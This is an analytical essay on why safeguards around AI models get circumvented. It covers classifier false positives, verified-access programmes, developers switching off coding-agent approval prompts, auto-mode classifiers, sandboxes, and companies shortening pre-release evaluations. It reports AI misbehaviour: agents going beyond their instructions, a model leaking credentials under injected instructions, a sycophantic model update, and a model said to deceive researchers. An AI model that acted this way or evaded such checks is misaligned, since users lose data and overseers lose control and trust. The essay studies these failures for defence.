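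Measuring a jailbreak against available tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, because blocking one jailbreak achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's model are then rated less severe. The scale also measures only what attackers gain, not how many honest users a fix would obstruct. A low rating is therefore a reason for caution about a fix that would obstruct many of them, but it cannot show whether the fix is worthwhile.

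### Narrower blocks in August and September

Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 7 August. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from these rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

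The reduction is large partly because Fable 5 had been blocking almost every biology question. In August, Anthropic described the figure as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This second group is narrower, and a classifier could block far fewer of these requests while still blocking most professional work. Anthropic did not publish a matching figure for how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses.

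Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now go to Fable 5, and clinicians can use it for more of their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. The pharmacist's question about fatal doses could count as either clinical work, which Anthropic wants to allow, or toxicology, which it doesn't.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, changed the rule that the Amazon researchers had circumvented. Anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the classifiers still block searches of compiled programs because these are more often an attacker's technique, whereas defenders usually have the source code. The classifiers also still block penetration testing and exploit writing. The new rule depends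 on what kind of file the user submits, which a classifier can check much more easily than how hard a vulnerability is to find, the basis of the July rules.

Anthropic says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. In the same announcement, it also says that the safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Some of the reduction comes from permitting searches for vulnerabilities, and blocking those searches was not a false positive if the old rules meant to block them. The figure therefore combines a change of policy with better classification. The comparison is with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the classifier introduced in July, some of the reduction may just undo the extra false positives that classifier caused.

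According to the system card, Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin than before because the model is more capable, but it also has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because a developer can stop blocking a whole kind of task and train the classifier to recognise harmless requests better, while blocking more of the remaining doubtful cases. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model.

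Fable 5.1 allowed more than Fable 5, but its safeguards were not noticeably easier to defeat in Anthropic's tests. An automated attacker did about as well against both models. It could make 400 calls to the model in each attempt and backtrack whenever it was blocked. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did produce one, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic commissioned this work and reported its results.

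The September change supports Moussouris's diagnosis, because Anthropic decided within three months that the request Fable 5 had refused was acceptable from anyone. It doesn't prove that the original block was a mistake, because other models had improved in the meantime, which reduces the extra help an attacker gets from Fable, and Anthropic was under commercial pressure. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Counts of jailbreaks don't include customers who look for another product because of the safeguards.

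### Verified access

A developer that allows a task for everyone also allows it for attackers. Verified access lets the developer keep the task blocked for the public but allow it for people who can show who they are and what they do. OpenAI began such a programme in February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had created friction for people working in good faith, since a request to find vulnerabilities could come from a defender or an attacker. In April, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

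Anthropic took longer to open its strongest model to applicants. When it launched Fable 5, it had no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In August, it announced a partial alternative, adding Mythos 5 to Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests repairs for people to review (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). By October, the company was accepting applications for three tiers of access to its recent models, including Mythos 5.1. It has a separate programme for life scientists.

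According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company aims to decide on an application, or ask for more information, within seven business days. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days for Mythos. These waits are manageable for a planned project but too long for a team that has just discovered a break-in. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because it cannot confirm what the organisation does, because a government might compel the organisation to hand over access, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic reviews each new organisation for the highest tier together with the US government.

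To join OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which makes it harder for an attacker to take over a verified account. The programme is not open in every region. OpenAI warns that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Approval doesn't remove every block. For example, the Astra model keeps its standard safeguards for people in Daybreak Blue, the tier open to individuals.

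These programmes are controls too, and they produce their own false positives. OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error, apologised, and asked them to reapply without guaranteeing approval. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher at a large company reported passing the identity check but still being ineligible, although Anthropic's programme had accepted them immediately. Support staff said they could do nothing. In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, users complained that previously approved researchers could not get through verification again. A few forum posts cannot show how often this happens, and neither company's guidance gives the share of legitimate applicants it turns away.

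Verification works best for people with an employer, a recognised job and time to wait. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later version of the model that still sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to weaker models, and directs teams whose legitimate work suffers to the verification programmes. A student or occasional open-source volunteer may not qualify, or may not think one question justifies an application. They can accept the weaker model's answer, use another company's product or reword the request.

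## Developers who switch off approval prompts

A security researcher who wants fewer blocks from Claude has to apply for verified access and wait, but a programmer can switch off nearly all of a coding agent's permission prompts with one setting. Other programmers leave the prompts on and click "approve" without reading them. This is harder to detect because careless and careful approvals look the same in the records.

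### How an agent asks, and how developers avoid being asked

In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It waits for the developer to approve or reject each one. A developer can get dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a working day.

Developers can avoid approval prompts by writing an allow-rule, which approves matching commands in advance. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests, while a blanket rule covers every shell command. Allowing all commands that begin with "python" has much the same effect as a blanket rule, because Python will run any program the agent writes. Developers can also choose "don't ask again" when a prompt appears, or start the agent in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts and safety checks.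 A few protections remain in bypass mode, such as a prompt before the agent deletes a critical directory. Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone uses the mode and doesn't repeat it once they accept.

According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% allowed every shell command, but another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools that were nearly as permissive. 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

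Not all of this is circumvention. The 62% includes people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command, and some of the bypass sessions presumably ran on isolated machines, where Anthropic permits the setting. The broad allow-rules are better evidence of a problem with the prompts. Developers who wrote these rules kept the prompts on but exempted some of the most powerful commands, probably because those commands triggered prompts most often.

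Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also found ways around approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let every command beginning with "python" run without approval. Others switched to Full Access mode, which removes all restrictions. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with that copy's checks turned off.

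### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users' 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful person should approve them. If 5 in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all commands, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which examines each request that reaches it, approves 99.1%.

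When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, however, developers reject it 39% of the time, so a general habit of deferring to the agent cannot explain the 97%. A plan also gives developers more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans among the most informative things that agents present for approval, whereas a typical command prompt shows one line of raw code.

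However, the 39% may include safe plans that developers rejected for solving the wrong problem, since rejecting a plan is the ordinary way to ask for a better one. Plans therefore deserve rejection more often than commands do. The difference in rejection rates makes it more likely that developers pay little attention to commands, but it can't show how many dangerous commands they miss.

Inattention also has more than one possible cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent. In other cases, the prompt contains too little information for users to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had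 turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands, and a developer could not tell from even a careful reading of the prompt what the script would do.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's test with planted commands, described earlier, measures those misses more directly. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered, and nothing dangerous ran, whatever they answered. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in place of a person, judged the same commands.

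| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the classifier also tended to be harder for people to catch.

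Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many mostly harmless actions. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A short break every 20 prompts might bring the rate back to 17%, but testers would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

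The experiment itself may have caused some of the early misses. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm anything of theirs, so they had much less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. The experiment therefore can't establish how often developers miss dangerous commands in their own work, and its miss rate could be too high or too low.

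The experiment also compared only one kind of error, the failure to stop a harmful command. A classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands its classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and wants customers to leave its agents running for longer. These problems cast doubt on the exact size of the gap, but they could hardly explain the whole difference between 14% and 89%.

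### Alarms and alerts in hospitals

Hospitals had the same problem long before coding agents existed. Staff who hear many alarms, most of them false or unimportant, become less responsive to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heartbeat, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

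Drew and colleagues also recount the death of a patient in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Some staff silence alarms from the central station without checking the patient, or disable them permanently, which is the nearest equivalent to bypass mode. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Nobody noticed in time because someone had silenced the alarm.

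Alert fatigue could arise because people receive too much to sort through at once, or because they get used to a warning over time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the computer records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, as it should have if clinicians were getting used to them.

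These results support sending fewer and less repetitive reminders over changing how they look. The clinicians compared had different patients, so the number of reminders may not be the only cause. The results also can't explain the testers' decline, which happened within a single session.

Hospital records support the same caution about high approval rates. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 cases in which doctors and other prescribers had overridden a drug-interaction warning. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, even though the cases came only from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Most of these overrides were therefore reasonable responses to unhelpful warnings, but some of the others raised a patient's risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

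A coding agent stops at each approval prompt until the developer answers, whereas a nurse can leave an alarm sounding and carry on with other work. Every prompt delays the developer's task, and approving it is usually the quickest way to restart the agent. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to bypass them than the number of prompts alone would suggest.

### A classifier in place of the prompt

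Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans in August. A later version of Claude Code extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode uses several steps to decide what to do with each action.

1. **Setting rules aside.** When a developer enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow-rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as those for all shell commands or all Python commands. Otherwise the classifier would never see the commands that can do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as one for running tests, stay in force, and the broad ones return when the developer leaves the mode.
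2. **Letting routine actions through.** The agent can read files and edit most files in the project without review. Developers can inspect and undo those edits later.
3. **Choosing what the classifier reads.** Other actions go to the classifier, along with the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. It also withholds the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions.
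4. **A fast first stage.** The classifier gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking. Actions that pass go ahead.
5. **A slower second stage.** The classifier reconsiders the flagged actions, this time reasoning in writing, and releases most of the harmless ones.
6. **Blocking, then asking.** Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way to do the task and not to evade the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the developer.

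Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of the company's own incidents, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this, since the job might be someone else's.

The redesign lowers *c*, the burden of complying, by asking the developer far less often. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. But *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt, concluded that asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. Auto mode partly meets this condition, because it tells the developer about actions that the classifier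 has repeatedly blocked. However, it never asks the developer about a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows.

### What 52 dangerous actions can show

Before the March release, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also tested it on 52 dangerous actions from real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of these, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. The second stage therefore removed most of the false positives but also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

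The 0.4% figure is precise for work like that of Anthropic's employees, but the 17% figure rests on nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample supports little more than the claim that the classifier catches most such actions but misses a substantial minority. It can't show whether the classifier had improved by August, when it missed 11% of the planted commands, because those commands were clearly dangerous and the 52 actions were often more ambiguous. The sample also omits dangers that everyone overlooked, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

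In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorised. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't clearly permit an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic said it had tried changing the classifier's instructions to correct this but had found no fix that did more good than harm.

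Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three agents 128 tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions, such as to delete old files without saying whose. They recorded each action the agents submitted for approval and compared the approval decisions with a reference answer. They then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and submitted the same actions again.

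| Agent | Forbidden actions approved in the original runs | Approved on resubmission, original request | Approved on resubmission, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% |

With the limits stated, the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. For Claude Code, the rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted a forbidden action. Most of the original errors had a cause outside the checkers, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that were neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

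These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but they don't contradict them. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and Claude Code's result rests on only 24 actions. Its checker was inconsistent even on those, approving 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds. The added sentences also came from the answer key, so they were complete, which a busy developer's instructions seldom are.

Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger Claude model as the checker, and the number of forbidden actions it approved fell from 10 to 1. This happened only because the model refused to judge any of the requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134. A team that counted only the forbidden actions approved would have adopted a checker that developers would soon want to switch off.

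### Sandboxes and the Codex reviewer

A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach, so nobody has to judge each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. A hijacked agent with open network access could send private files to an attacker, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. The agent asks for permission only when it needs something outside these limits. Sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

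A sandbox can also stop actions that a reviewer would approve. In an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions. Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes has little basis for blocking the transfer, since the user gave the instructions, but a sandbox that blocks unapproved addresses would stop it regardless of who requested it.

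A sandbox can't judge the purpose of the actions it allows. In another Anthropic product, the network rules correctly allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, but an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use that connection to move a user's files into the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by also checking which account a request belonged to. Sandboxes also take effort to configure and interrupt any task that needs a new connection, which gives developers a reason to turn them off too.

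OpenAI combined the two methods in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate AI agent reviews its requests to go outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits don't change. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts.

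OpenAI's Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in a test of agents exceeding their instructions. Anthropic's classifier caught 83%, but the two figures aren't comparable because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Yang and colleagues found a separate fault in how the reviewer makes decisions. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. OpenAI warns that people have misled the reviewer in tests and that it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

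Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which has no classifier. The Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks without the classifier, so the test provides very little evidence about auto mode. It provides more evidence about Auto-review, since 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol ran without it.

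### Developers who do read the prompts

The testers' 13.6% is an average, and a careful developer may do much better. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that this is because developers know which files and jobs they meant, even when they haven't said so, while a classifier can only infer this from what they wrote.

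Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Developers chose their own mode, and those with the riskiest work may have kept manual approval for that reason. An AI model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not represent the rest.

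Some developers already decide whether to approve actions manually based on how much harm a mistake could do. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is. But it keeps the number of prompts small and limits them to occasions when the developer has a reason to read them.

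Experienced users oversee agents differently from new users. Anthropic found that they approve actions automatically about twice as often but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may be watching the overall direction instead of each step, which resembles the attention that developers give to plans. This works only if they notice a problem before the damage is done, which is harder when one person runs several agents at once and impossible when a command deletes a database in a second.

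## Companies that shorten or skip evaluations and monitoring

A company that releases a badly tested model puts everyone who uses it at risk, while a developer who approves a bad command might lose a database. Evaluating a finished model before launch delays sales and gives competitors time to catch up. These disadvantages are immediate and certain, but nobody sees the accidents that an evaluation prevents.

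Suppose that two more weeks of testing would cost a company $20 million in delayed sales and reduce the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. If the failure would do $10 billion of damage, the testing would prevent $100 million of damage on average. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the testing would save it only $10 million on average. For the company, the burden of complying (*c*) is then $20 million, twice the $10 million burden of circumventing (*g*).

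Experience is unlikely to correct the mistake. If the extra testing halves the risk of a serious failure from 2% to 1% per launch, a company that skips it still has an 82% chance of getting through ten launches without one. If the testing is useless and the risk is 1% either way, the chance is 90%. Ten clean launches are therefore only 1.1 times as likely if the testing is useless. They are almost no evidence that it is, but managers may well find them persuasive.

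### How standards slip

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) pictured everyday work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe work. People constantly vary how they do their jobs. Managers favour variations that save money and staff favour those that save effort, so work drifts towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push it back, but only while they last.

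Extra layers of protection can hide this drift, because neglecting one layer has no visible effect and nobody learns that the others now matter more. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping company had decided separately on passenger numbers, timetables and docking, and none could see how these decisions combined. At an AI company, the staff who shorten an evaluation may rely on a monitor to catch what they miss, while the staff who run the monitor rely on the evaluation being thorough.

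Rasmussen's model predicts that a company facing a deadline will cut an evaluation a little at a time and notice no effect until several defences fail together. His evidence came largely from investigations of disasters, which leave out organisations that drifted without an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a simulation based on his theory. This shows that the theory is coherent, but not that companies behave this way.

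The other classic account concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket, called O-rings, had failed in the cold. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct by managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, she recalls discovering that the apparent violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". Investigators had seen waivers as reckless, but NASA had a formal procedure for granting them.

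Vaughan found that the same cycle had repeated for years:

1. A test or flight produced a sign of danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledged it.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

Each review took the previous decision as its standard, so NASA moved from a conservative standard in 1977 to a very risky one in 1986 without noticing how far it had gone. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had added heat-resistant putty to protect the joints, and every safe return seemed to confirm that their repairs worked. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for hospital safety staff, lists two causes she identified besides the schedule: knowledge scattered among secretive groups, and a culture of explaining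 away unwelcome test results.

Vaughan's account predicts that a rushed launch will have its paperwork in order, because staff will have recorded, discussed and accepted each worrying result. An investigator who looks only for broken rules will find none. A company that shortens its own evaluation may not even be circumventing it in the strict sense, since the company designed the control and can approve any exception. It is more useful to ask what made the evaluation easy to set aside:

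- **Speed:** it takes longer than the release schedule allows.
- **Authority:** a bad result has no power to stop a launch.
- **Waivers:** an exception costs nothing to grant.
- **Ownership:** the company can rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

Outsiders know very little about how often companies shorten or override evaluations, because companies seldom publish how long each test took or which warnings they overrode. The public record consists mainly of a few admissions, some leaks to newspapers and statements by people who have resigned. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, but this may have more to do with how much the company discloses and its staff leak than with how it compares with its rivals.

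In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes an unnamed tester who thought the company should have been becoming more cautious.

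OpenAI had promised to have specialists fine-tune its models on custom data to find out whether someone could adapt them for a purpose such as developing biological weapons. The sources also complained that it had done this only with older, less capable models. They said OpenAI had tested some "checkpoints", which are versions saved before a model is finished, instead of the version it released.

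OpenAI defended its schedule, saying that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This defence could be right, because how long a test takes is a poor measure of its quality. A program can send a model thousands of questions overnight that would take people weeks to type. Testers can also reuse tests they invented for an earlier model. If the faster process finds the same problems, shortening the schedule does no harm. A company could check this by running the old and new processes on the same model, preferably one with planted faults, and comparing the results.

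Automation cannot shorten every test. Outside experts need time to learn how a model behaves, and a fine-tuning test requires data, specialists and further training. The complaint that OpenAI skipped fine-tuning tests on its newer models is therefore more serious than the complaint about how many days it spent on testing. OpenAI is also criticized for testing earlier checkpoints rather than the final version. How much this matters depends on what changed afterwards, which a short repeat of the most important tests on the final version could show.

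The pressure on schedules has since increased. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a 2026 memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledges that "release cycles have come down greatly". According to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, in September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra and then two more GPT-6 models within weeks. If a company released a model every six weeks, a 26-week evaluation of one model would finish after four newer ones had come out. The company would either shorten the evaluation or launch without waiting for the result.

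### A warning without the power to stop a launch

A company's own admission is stronger evidence than a leak. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it came to release a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

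The update generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so this impression was the main warning. The company launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

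The testers had no formal power to stop the update. Before release, a model had to pass tests that mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to decide on releases. A tester could report a problem through the proper channel, and the launch could still go ahead without anyone breaking a rule, much as at NASA. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over people who had used the model.

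The testing had another weakness, which more time would not have fixed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and its A/B tests relied partly on the same ratings. A model that learned to please people would therefore do well in both training and testing.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Testers may have had similar doubts about many earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. Without a count of those doubts, we can't tell how many good updates OpenAI would lose if any tester could veto a launch. Letting testers delay a launch for a few days while someone investigates would be much less likely to lose good updates.

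After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. In September 2026, it stopped a major launch, confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because internal testing showed that the model did not meet its safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had been due in October. Gangwar writes that it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

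Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had not treated problems like these as grounds for blocking a launch, so the cancellation is some evidence that the reform worked. But it is a single case, and the company had other reasons for caution by then. Employees at several AI companies were warning publicly about catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed a call for the industry to slow down. OpenAI had also just released three other models, so it lost less by cancelling a fourth than a company with nothing else to sell would have.

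### Late reports and rewritten rules

A company can avoid a requirement by deciding that it doesn't cover a particular kind of launch. OpenAI published safety reports for "big new launches", but it expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Google called its March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and published the model card, a summary of the model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced.

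A late or missing report prevents outsiders from checking a company's tests before people start using the model, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped them. The company also chooses the label that excuses the late or missing report. It doesn't have to justify the label to anyone else, and the label has no end date.

Companies have also changed their safety frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The new version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its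 framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short.

A revision can be an honest correction. The first frameworks dealt with models that nobody had yet built, and companies need to be able to fix the mistakes in them. A revision is more suspicious if the old rule would have stopped a model that the company was about to release. The change on manipulation doesn't clearly meet that test, because OpenAI had rated its earlier model o1 a medium risk for persuasion, and the old framework allowed the release of medium-risk models.

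The clause about competitors is more worrying because it applies when the pressure to launch is strongest. In Rasmussen's model, competition pushes work towards the safety boundary, and under this clause it can also become a reason to move that boundary.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published his reasons in *The Atlantic*. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Unlike the sources for the 2025 story, he gave his name, and he had seen firsthand in his job how launches worked.

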